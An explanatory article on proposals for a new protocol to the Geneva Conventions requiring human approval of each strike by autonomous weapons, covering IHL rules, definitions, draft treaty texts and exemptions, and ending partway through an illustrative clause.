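# Proposals for a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions requiring a human decision for each attack by an autonomous weapon

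## The Geneva Conventions, autonomous weapons and the proposed rule

The Geneva Conventions are four treaties that states adopted in 1949 to protect people who take no part in a war's fighting or can no longer fight, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. They are central to international humanitarian law (IHL), which also limits how armies may fight. The Conventions do not mention autonomous weapons, which pick out targets and strike them without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have had simple weapons of this sort for decades and are now getting more capable ones. One proposal for governing them is a new protocol to the Conventions that would require a human operator to decide on every use of force before it happens.

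### Two families of treaties

The First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, and the Second protects wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of forces at sea. The Third covers prisoners of war. The Fourth covers civilians, mainly those in enemy territory or under occupation. It was the only wholly new treaty of the four, according to *The origins of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to these treaties. All four apply to wars between states, but only Article 3, which is common to all of them, applies to fighting between a government and armed groups, or among armed groups.

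The 1949 Conventions contain few rules on how a force may choose its targets. States wrote most of that law in 1977, in Additional Protocol I. An additional protocol is a separate treaty that adds to the Conventions and binds only the states that join it. There are three so far, and a protocol on human decisions would be the fourth. Additional Protocol I covers wars between states and wars in which a people fights colonial domination, foreign occupation or a racist regime, according to the ICRC's *Summary of the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2005). Additional Protocol II, also from 1977, covers only civil wars in which organised armed groups control enough territory to keep up military operations, and it has far fewer rules on targeting. Additional Protocol III, from 2005, only adds a protective emblem, the red crystal, to the red cross and the red crescent.

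The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is separate from the Geneva Conventions but also has protocols. The convention itself is mostly procedural. Its rules on weapons are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and a state that joins must accept at least two, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains. Any member may propose a further protocol on a conventional weapon that the existing ones don't cover, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States added a protocol this way in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them.

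The numbering invites confusion, because "Protocol I" can mean either the main treaty on targeting or a short ban on one type of fragment.

| Protocol | To the Geneva Conventions | To the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wars between states, including targeting (1977) | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| II | Larger civil wars (1977) | Mines and booby-traps (amended 1996) |
| III | The red crystal emblem (2005) | Incendiary weapons |
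| IV | None | Blinding lasers (1995) |
| V | None | Unexploded and abandoned munitions (2003) |

A new protocol to the Geneva Conventions is easily confused with one to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), partly because CCW states meet in Geneva. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on "a new protocol on autonomous weapons" to the CCW, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Their proposal did not specify any prohibitions or restrictions. News from Geneva about a protocol on "killer robots" is nearly always about the CCW talks. These began in 2014 and now take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which decides by consensus.

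Adding the rule to the Geneva Conventions would have different legal consequences from adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A CCW protocol regulates a category of weapon, while a fourth additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions would sit alongside the general rules on attacks, which apply to all weapons. The existing treaties also cover different wars. Additional Protocol I covers only wars between states and the wars of liberation it treats like them, but since 2004 the CCW has also covered civil wars for states that accept an amendment to its first article. Drafters would have to decide which wars a new Geneva protocol would cover.

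### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC define it in nearly the same words, and Sari (2026) quotes a similar definition from the GGE's chair.

Compare two aircraft. The first is a remotely piloted drone. Its operator, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watches a video feed, settles on a particular truck and fires. The drone may fly itself between waypoints and the missile may steer itself to the truck, but neither feature makes the weapon autonomous, because a person chose the target. The second is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. A crew launches it to search an area for a certain type of air-defence radar. Its sensors compare incoming signals with a stored "target profile",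 a general description of what that type of radar looks like to the sensor, and when the two match the munition dives. The crew chose the type of target, the area and the length of the search. It did not choose which radar, and it may not know in advance when or where the strike will come. (Some loitering munitions let an operator pick the target through a camera. In that mode they belong with the drone.)

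The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine goes off when its sensor or trigger detects a person or vehicle. It also includes the automatic guns that ships use against incoming missiles and similar defences on tanks, but excludes software that only recommends targets to a human being. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that a category running from landmines to missile interceptors is too wide to be very useful in debate, and they want a base definition that people can narrow for each purpose. That seems right for scholarship, but the breadth is a practical problem for a treaty, because any rule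 on "autonomous weapons" will cover old defensive equipment unless the drafters exempt it.

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The definition covers systems that can find, choose and strike a target with deadly effect without the operator taking part in those steps. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair put two interpretations on record. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The second is that giving a weapon a class of targets, within which it finds the objects to strike itself, does not take it outside the definition. The chair distinguished this from giving it a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.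 Sending a munition to look for tanks therefore differs from sending it against a column of tanks that a scout has just reported.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe human involvement by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. For example, a ship's gun that defends against missiles has a human *in* the loop if the computer tracks an incoming object but the gun fires only after an officer approves the shot. The human is *on* the loop if the gun fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it, and *out* of the loop if it fires by itself and nobody can intervene. The labels describe how a weapon is used, and the same gun may allow more than one of these uses.

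If the officer does nothing, the gun fires when the officer is "on" the loop but not when the officer is "in" it. The US definition that Lundgren and Wood quote expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. The ICRC finds that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises in real time and can intervene.

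A weapon that always waits for approval does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. A rule that a person must approve each strike would therefore amount to a ban on using weapons in autonomous mode, though the same hardware could stay in service with the approval step switched on.

### The rules every attack must meet

Three rules of IHL govern the choice of targets for any weapon. Additional Protocol I contains all three, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have joined the treaty.

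*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because of wounds, are not lawful targets either.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could foresee when deciding to attack, so an unexpectedly bad result does not by itself prove a violation.

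*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take, as far as feasible, to verify targets and keep civilian harm low. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The drone's operator can apply these rules to one truck at the moment of firing. The loitering munition's crew has a harder task because, in the ICRC's view, it must judge before launch every strike the munition might make, over the whole area and for as long as it flies, and must allow for foreseeable changes. This may be manageable if the target is a military radar, which stays a military object. It is harder with a civilian bus, which can carry troops in the morning and return to civilian use by noon.

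### One launch order, ten strikes

All three rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The term *engagement*, which treaty law does not define, is narrower and means one application of force to one target or target group.

Suppose a commander gives a single order to launch ten loitering munitions against an enemy's air-defence network. Over the next two hours, each munition finds and destroys a different radar. There is disagreement over how many attacks these ten engagements count as.

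Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that Article 49 does not settle when an attack begins or ends. An attack might begin when a technician programs the target profile, when the crew activates the weapon, or only when the weapon starts to search. New instructions in mid-flight might start a new attack, which would presumably require a new legal assessment. The ICRC counts ten attacks in a case like this one, each starting at activation. It argues that people must make the legal assessments and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can do so only beforehand. It also draws on the law of mines, under which several duties apply at the moment a soldier lays the mine. The United States took a looser view in a 2019 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote. It said that a single firing might be only part of an attack,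 and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. On that view, the two hours could well make up one attack.

These readings differ slightly less on proportionality. Several states insist on measuring military advantage against the attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve one objective. It gives the example of loitering munitions used against the radars of an air-defence system. Where the strikes have no such connection, the attacker must weigh the advantage of each one separately.

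The proposed protocol's effect depends largely on whether it requires a human decision for each *attack* or each *engagement*. If it said "attack", the commander's single order could be enough under the American reading. Under the ICRC's reading, the commander would have to consider ten attacks, but could consider them all before launch, without knowing which radars the munitions would find. A requirement for each engagement would be far stricter. Someone would have to approve every strike after the munition had found its radar and before it dived, which would require a working radio link and a person free to answer. The word "group" in the definition allows some flexibility, since one approval might cover several radars on a single site.

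### The rule and the three positions on it

The per-engagement rule would require a human operator to decide on each engagement before an autonomous weapon uses force. Its supporters want to put it in a new additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, alongside the existing law on attacks.

Others want binding rules but would not require human approval for each attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people and limits the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC also wants limits on how long and how widely these weapons operate, and supervisors who can switch them off. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly includes a limit on "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake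 autonomously" among its measures. That limit could allow ten such engagements, for example, whereas the per-engagement rule would allow none.

A third camp wants no new treaty. At the GGE's September 2026 session, Turkey opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument and said for the record that the agreed text should not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States and Russia matter more here because they have the technology. Most states favoured a binding agreement when the CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026, as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but those two were reluctant. The conference opened a path towards an agreement on regulating the weapons, but according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous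 weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition kept it from ordering treaty talks.

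## The case for a human decision on each engagement

No state appears to have proposed text for a fourth additional protocol on autonomous weapons. The calls for one come from private individuals. Better-known advocates of human control want either an agreement *like* the Geneva Conventions or human approval of strikes under whatever treaty states will accept. Most of their reasons would apply equally to any of these treaties.

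### Calls for a Geneva protocol

In 2024 an opinion article in the Kyiv Post urged governments to begin the "undoubtedly lengthy process" of adding a protocol to the Geneva Conventions to control battlefield AI. The article offered no draft and did not propose approval of each strike. Jason Lo's online petition, *Ban AI Killer Drones under the Geneva Convention*, which had three signatures at one count, comes closer to requiring a human decision on each attack. Lo wants a protocol, either to the Geneva Conventions or to the CCW, against any lethal weapon that lacks meaningful human oversight "in targeting and engagement". He also suggests inspections of military AI projects and a "certifiable" human-in-the-loop mechanism in every weapon system.

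Lo worries mainly about speed. He writes that human pilots struggle to manage more than five drones, whereas software could coordinate hundreds, so each side that automates pressures the other to follow. Two automated forces might then escalate a skirmish into a war within minutes, much as trading algorithms have crashed markets before anyone understood why. Requiring a person to approve each strike would slow this down. But if Lo is right that people are the slowest part of the process, a force that requires human approval will be at a disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't. He doesn't expect one country's restraint to last, so he wants a global ban.

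Legal scholars who find the existing law inadequate do not necessarily want to add to the Geneva Conventions. Spencer (2024), in *Robots in the Sky*, argues that the Hague and Geneva treaties do not adequately address autonomous weapons. *Killer Instinct*, a note in the Texas Law Review, also finds IHL insufficient but recommends a disarmament treaty instead. Even the ICRC, in an August 2026 advocacy paper, asked states to negotiate a new protocol through the CCW.

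The Geneva Conventions are appealing because almost every state has joined them and many people who know no other law of war have heard of them. But a new protocol would start with no parties.

### Approval under any treaty

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that has campaigned against these weapons for over a decade, uses reasoning close to that behind the per-engagement rule. In a 2018 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it objected that fully autonomous weapons go beyond armed drones because no human would make the final decision to use force "in individual attacks". The group asked CCW states to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban them.

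The standard it proposed was "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term for enough human involvement that a person can understand, direct and answer for the use of force. This standard covers more than approval of each strike. In its later work on the elements of a treaty, Human Rights Watch divided meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components. A person could presumably approve a strike without having meaningful control, for instance if the screen showed too little to judge by.

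*Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (Welsh, 2019) contains two partial drafts. One of them, written for the CCW, requires a human between the selection of a target and the use of force. In 2022, states considered a draft ban that would have become the CCW's sixth protocol, according to the Philippine News Agency.

### Geoffrey Hinton's position

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is probably the most famous person to have linked autonomous weapons with the Geneva Conventions. He supported a ban long before he became a public figure. Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots* lists three endorsements: in 2013 he joined more than 270 experts who wanted to ban weapons that decide on violent force without human control, in 2015 he signed a much larger appeal, and in 2017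 he urged Canada's prime minister to take a stand.

Hinton's remarks about treaties are looser than these endorsements. In May 2023 he favoured an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*. A year later he predicted that "we may get things like the Geneva Convention eventually", but only after "very nasty things" had happened, as with chemical weapons, according to RTÉ's *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*. That is a forecast about how states behave, and it does not propose a protocol or a rule for each strike. (The ban on chemical warfare that followed the First World War is in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which isn't part of the Geneva Conventions.)

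He also explains in Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run 'lots of safety experiments'* that ordinary AI legislation won't be enough because it always contains a clause exempting military uses.

In June 2026 Hinton told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had changed his view, and he called the question "more complicated than I used to think", as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*. According to the Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI "more complicated"*, he used to think that people should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons. But he said Ukraine was surviving because of drones, and when both sides fight with them he found it "very hard to argue that one country should refuse". He remained uneasy and called the situation "a mess".

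This is a real change of mind, but I would be wary of counting it as evidence against the per-engagement rule.

Both accounts add that human pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones, and a piloted drone would satisfy the rule. Hinton's point also concerns one country refusing alone, whereas a treaty is supposed to make both sides refuse. For Ukraine, that would require Russia to join and comply, but Russia has resisted a binding agreement.

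### Proportionality and the facts of the moment

The legal argument for the rule begins with the judgement that proportionality requires. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve, and both can change within minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that people weigh these factors using legal and ethical judgement developed over a lifetime. A weapon follows its algorithms, and no programmer can prepare it for every situation. So a person must make the judgement, shortly enough before the strike that it reflects the facts at that time.

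States in the GGE agreed in 2023 that compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions requires control over autonomous weapons, as the ICRC noted in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. But the word "control" does not specify who must decide what, or when. Some lawyers deny that the duty to take precautions requires any human judgement in targeting.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "a person must judge" to "a person must judge just before the strike". The legal test is what an attacker could foresee when deciding to attack, and commanders often decide well in advance. A cruise missile can fly for an hour after launch without anyone looking at the target again. If that can be lawful, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon could not lawfully spend an hour searching for warships over an empty stretch of sea. The argument for a late decision is much stronger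 in a town, where the passengers on a bus may have changed since launch. It therefore supports requiring human approval for some engagements better than for all of them.

Another objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. Human Rights Watch reports the claim that autonomous weapons would process data faster and would not feel the fear and anger that can lead to civilian deaths. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. A machine could wait longer because it does not have to protect its own life. Human Rights Watch replies that a machine also lacks compassion and the reluctance to kill that most people feel.

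Both effects are plausible, and only evidence from comparable conditions could show which is larger. That evidence would not settle the part of the legal argument that concerns proportionality. Engineers can measure how often software mistakes a bus for a tank because there is a correct answer to check against, but there is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths destroying a given bridge would justify. A low error rate in recognising bridges is therefore little evidence that software can judge proportionality.

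### Someone to answer for the strike

Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew and intended. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, for example, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach if the person acts wilfully, knowing that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and it results in death or serious injury.

If a loitering munition mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and kills the children aboard, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. No court can try the munition. The programmer designed it to hit troop carriers, the commander sent it to find some, and neither knew about the bus. Human Rights Watch calls this an "accountability gap". The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Jacobin interviewed for *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), made an influential version of the argument in 2007, holding that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if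 nobody can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.

Supporters of a per-engagement rule can draw on the ICRC's warning, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, that users likely will not know who or what the weapon will strike. If a weapon struck a bus under this rule, an operator would have looked at the bus and approved the strike, and investigators could ask what that operator saw.

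Some lawyers doubt that there is an accountability gap, including Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) in *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch. They would hold responsible the people who acted before the strike. A court can judge a commander's choice to send a munition into a town knowing that it cannot tell buses from troop carriers. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for wilful attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court's general standard is stricter, so the size of the gap depends partly on the court. The state can also owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

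In the remaining case, a commander tests the weapon properly and launches it with good reason, but it fails in a way nobody foresaw. Perhaps no one is criminally liable then, but the same is true when a guided bomb hits a house because its steering jammed.

The per-engagement rule would not guarantee a conviction either. An operator who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would generally also lack criminal intent. The rule would let investigators identify who made the decision and when, which is useful, but less so than its supporters sometimes suggest. It might also direct blame at a junior operator when the fault lay with whoever bought a poor sensor.

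### Dignity

In an argument from dignity, Human Rights Watch contends that even a weapon that adequately protected human life could not respect human dignity, because it could not appreciate what a life is worth or what its loss means. It would reduce its targets to objects. Spencer calls this "reducing a human life to a data point". On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine would wrong a soldier it killed, including one whom a human could lawfully have killed.

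Human Rights Watch gives the dignity argument a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which a Russian diplomat proposed at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Where no treaty covers a case, the modern version in Additional Protocol I protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about the clause's force. Some read it only as a reminder that what treaties do not forbid may still be unlawful under custom. Others think a weapon can be illegal simply because it offends against humanity or public conscience. The jurist Antonio Cassese took the middle view that the clause guides the interpretation of doubtful rules. The dignity argument makes autonomous weapons illegal today only on a fairly strong reading of the clause, but supporters of a new treaty can offer dignity as a reason to change the law without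 relying on that reading.

One objection to the dignity argument is that people also kill by category. International humanitarian law generally lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew that shells a trench never learns who was in it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it, and requiring a human decision on each engagement would not change that. An operator who approves a box drawn around a figure on a screen may also be responding to a data point.

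Defenders may answer that the operator can at least see that a person is there and hold fire. That seems to be a real moral difference, though it depends on the operator having the time and information to notice the person. The dignity argument gives no reason for a human to approve a strike on an unmanned radar, but it does apply to a tank with a crew inside, which the ICRC's proposals would let an autonomous weapon attack. Someone concerned mainly with dignity should probably want a rule about strikes that kill people, however the target is classified.

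### One clear line

Supporters can also argue that a per-engagement rule is clearer law than a requirement for "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control. An instructor can teach the test, whether a person approved the strike, in an afternoon. Whether control was "meaningful" or "appropriate" is a matter of degree, so a government under pressure can persuade itself that a little less control is still enough.

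British policy shows how loosely a commitment to human involvement can be worded. A witness before a UK Parliament committee recalled that in 2013 the government had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". By 2021 it opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The later wording may be more thoughtful, but it is easier to satisfy, since people are involved in designing and testing any weapon. The witness complained that everything depended on what the government meant by "autonomous weapon". A per-engagement rule would be open to the same complaint if states could argue over what counts as an engagement or an approval.

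The history of other weapons gives the argument some support. The ICRC points out that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them completely, and that some of the most effective bans, such as the ban on blinding lasers, came before the weapons were widely used. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that bans also stigmatise weapons, which has led even states outside the treaties to stop using them or use them far less.

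These precedents fit the per-engagement rule imperfectly. The mine treaty bans an object, so an inspector who finds a stockpile has found a violation. The per-engagement rule would ban only a way of using a weapon, which is harder to stigmatise. It is also too late to act before autonomous weapons exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but by 2026 the ICRC said they were a reality and "spreading fast".

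States can abandon clear rules too. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave formal notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. But they had to do this openly and then wait before leaving, whereas a government can relax its idea of "appropriate" control without telling anyone.

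## How the rule could be worded and which weapons it would stop

A rule requiring a human decision can ban many weapons or almost none, depending on what the person has to decide and when. The most developed wording is in drafts for a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the drafters of a Geneva protocol could borrow it. None of these drafts is under negotiation.

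### Welsh's two drafts

Welsh, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, based his drafts on three functions of targeting. *Defining* targets means deciding which classes of object a weapon may strike. *Selecting* means finding a particular object in one of those classes and aiming at it, and *engaging* means using force against it. For example, the crew of a loitering munition that attacks radars defines the target by loading the radar's profile, and the munition then selects and engages by itself.

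Both drafts require people to define the targets and to switch the weapon on. A "Responsible Officer" must understand what the weapon will attack and answer for its configuration, and the weapon must keep auditable logs. Draft A adds the per-engagement rule by requiring an officer to confirm each decision to engage "with a positive act". Draft B omits this rule and treats a person's definition of the target class as sufficient human control. Welsh took this idea from a 2015 report by two Dutch advisory bodies, which called it the "wider loop".

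Draft A's requirement alone would outlaw many weapons that navies and armies already use, so Welsh added exemptions for anti-tank and anti-ship mines, torpedoes that home in on sound, and missiles that home in on radar. Close-in defence guns that must fire too fast for human approval are also exempt, as long as an officer can watch the gun and abort.

Welsh lists five examples of weapons that Draft A would ban:

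- a drone named after Ron Arkin, a roboticist who has designed software meant to keep armed robots within the law
- an autonomous tank from the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov
- Taranis, a British experimental aircraft, if it used onboard autonomy to select and engage targets
- a future system that follows targeting rules people have reviewed
- a future system that makes its own targeting rules

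Draft B would ban only the last of these, and Welsh knew of no such weapon in 2019.

Draft A was his interpretation of what campaigners wanted. He thought Draft B had a better chance of consensus because it would ban no existing weapons. He argued that a weapon that sets its own targets is clearly unacceptable, since it is hard to see how a commander could be responsible for it. He doubted that any state had an interest in building one. He expected many people to oppose the rule-following system bitterly, but thought that states wanting top-tier air power might insist on keeping it legal.

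Draft B appeals to governments because it bans only weapons that nobody has or wants, so it would change very little. Draft A would change more, but its exemptions are for types of weapon that armed forces already own. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for radars and destroys them without anyone's approval. Welsh classes both the Harpy and the Kalashnikov tank as offensive weapons that select and engage targets on their own, yet Draft A allows the Harpy and bans the tank. The exemption has no cut-off date, so it would also cover new radar-hunting missiles.

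Draft A's text also doesn't match its explanation. Welsh explains that it prohibits a weapon if no human takes part in selecting and engaging and "there is no possibility of human intervention". A tank whose supervisor could stop it would be allowed under this explanation but prohibited by the article itself, which requires a positive act. If a treaty's negotiating record contained the same mismatch, governments could later argue that the treaty required only a human on the loop.

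### The 2022 draft Protocol VI

Eleven states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). It requires meaningful human control, which it defines partly as operators' ability to supervise the weapon effectively, to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation, and to undertake any necessary interaction, which "could either be directive or preventive". An order to fire is directive and an order to stop is preventive. Either is enough, so an officer who watches a gun and can switch it off probably satisfies the definition. The draft therefore falls short of requiring a human decision for each attack.

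Its main prohibition makes a weapon illegal if the weapon's autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control *and* its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, this permits a weapon that nobody controls, provided that its use otherwise complies with the law. The sponsors probably did not intend that. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the lack of control as sufficient grounds for prohibition. The next section of the same article partly addresses the problem by also obliging states to keep meaningful human control over a weapon's "entire life cycle". But a government that wanted such a weapon could still argue that the prohibition allows it, and changing "and" to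 "or" would remove that argument.

China's 2022 working paper shows how much a cumulative test can narrow a ban. Anand and Puscas report that it proposed prohibiting weapons that have all five listed features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The ban might therefore not cover a weapon with an off switch.

The eleven states would also ban developing, producing, possessing and transferring the prohibited weapons, whereas some other proposals cover only development and use. A ban this wide suits weapons that have no lawful use, but it fits a per-engagement rule badly because many weapons can operate with or without an approval step. A drafter could prohibit possession only of weapons that have no approval mode, and regulate the use of all others.

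### One approval for a swarm

Whether a swarm needs one approval or many depends on how the treaty defines an engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive setting American policy, has wording that a drafter could adapt. It calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As in the GGE chair's interpretation, a general class of targets does not count as such a group. (In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.)

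This wording would require a person to pick out the targets, however many drones were used. If an operator saw six rocket launchers parked in a field, one approval could cover all six, and the swarm's software could decide which drone hits which launcher. If the operator knew only that there were launchers somewhere in the valley, approval in advance would not be enough.

The American definition does not specify when a group of targets stops being the group the operator approved. If a convoy scatters and half of it drives into a village, the operator's approval was based on facts that are no longer true. The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further input, but this lets the commander set the limits. A treaty could make an approval expire after a fixed time, or once the targets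 leave the place where the operator saw them.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) favours an obligation to control the "use of force", partly because the phrase covers policing as well as war and applies to algorithms at every stage of targeting. That breadth is useful, but the phrase does not specify how many human decisions are required, so a drafter who wants one for each engagement has to add that requirement explicitly.

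### What the operator must know and be able to refuse

In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2020 briefing for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Docherty wants operators to understand who and what is in the area and what the weapon could select as a target, and to have enough time to deliberate. She does not consider merely switching a weapon on to be meaningful control.

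Chile and Mexico went further, proposing to the GGE that the operator must "be certain" that the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets reliably and predictably. This is stricter than existing law, which requires soldiers to do what is feasible to verify a target. Certainty is rare in war, so the requirement would either stop most strikes or lead operators to ignore it. Requiring operators to have the information a reasonable operator would need seems more workable.

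Draft A's "positive act" keeps the operator in the loop rather than merely on it. Without those words, a weapon that displays a target and fires after ten seconds unless someone objects might count as having approval. A drafter who wants to require approval should also avoid listing it as one option among several. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a US House bill that would subject lethal uses of autonomous weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would probably satisfy the bill.

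### When the link fails

An operator cannot approve an attack when the radio link to the weapon is lost, and enemies jam links on purpose. A treaty therefore needs a default for weapons that lose contact. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of the American directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications were not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped the sentence containing this rule.

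A 2021 outline by France and Germany called for communication links and the ability to deactivate a weapon, "unless technically not feasible". That exception could defeat the purpose of a rule requiring a human decision for each attack. Jamming makes a link unfeasible, so a side that jammed its enemy's links could release that enemy from the rule.

The 2012 approach is better, but it can endanger civilians, because a weapon that continues towards an approved target after losing contact cannot respond if children walk up to the target. Docherty lists the ability to abort in such a case, or when combatants surrender, among the features that can strengthen human control. A treaty that required this ability until impact would ban many ordinary homing missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Drafters will probably have to accept a short period in which the decision is final, and argue about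 its length.

### Missile defence and targets without people

Nearly everyone who has drafted such a rule would allow defence against missiles. A ship may have only seconds to respond, and the missile it shoots down has nobody inside. Docherty thinks the campaign's treaty would probably not restrict Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx gun, because both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions and allow a human to override them. The House bill exempts missile defence outright.

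An exemption for every target without people would be wider and harder to word. The 2012 American directive made approval easier for supervised defensive weapons, except for "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead requires such weapons to engage "materiel targets". In American military usage, materiel includes tanks and aircraft, so these targets may have people inside. The ICRC's proposals make a similar distinction between people and military objects. To protect a tank's crew, a drafter would have to write "uncrewed", and operators would then need a way to tell whether a vehicle was crewed.

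Another kind of exemption depends on performance. A bill from the Office of Senator Slotkin (2026) would let the US Secretary of Defense waive certain prohibitions on a system for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the system was no more likely than trained human operators doing the same job in equivalent conditions to produce a result the commander did not intend. A similar exemption in a treaty would address the objection that the treaty might outlaw a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. But each government would presumably certify its own weapons, using test data it would not want to publish. The test also compares results with the commander's intent, so it does not measure whether a strike was lawful.

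### Which wars, and whose weapons

A protocol with the same scope as Additional Protocol I would not cover civil wars. The 2022 draft avoids this gap by prohibiting the weapons it covers "under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch notes that the same phrase in the treaties on mines and chemical weapons applies in peacetime as well as war, so the draft's ban would also apply to the police. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions would normally apply only in armed conflict, and its drafters would have to decide whether it should also apply in peacetime.

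A separate question is whether the rule should bind armed groups. The 2022 draft places its duties on states and mentions non-state actors only as people who must not get hold of the weapons. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict", and the CCW's amended protocol on mines uses similar words for civil wars. Governments often worry that such wording gives rebels a kind of recognition, so Article 3 states that applying it does not affect the legal status of the parties. A per-engagement rule could include the same statement. States would have reason to object if the rule left armed groups out, because their armies would have to wait for approvals that their opponents did not need.

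### An illustrative clause and six weapons

The following clause is only an illustration of how these choices might fit together. No state or organisation has proposed it.

> 1. In any armed conflict, no party shall use force against a target that a sensor or software has selected unless a human operator has approved that engagement by a positive act.
> 2. The operator must have current information about the specific target or group of targets and its surroundings, and must have the time and authority to refuse.
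> 3. A weapon that loses contact with its operator may complete an engagement the operator has approved, but may not begin another.
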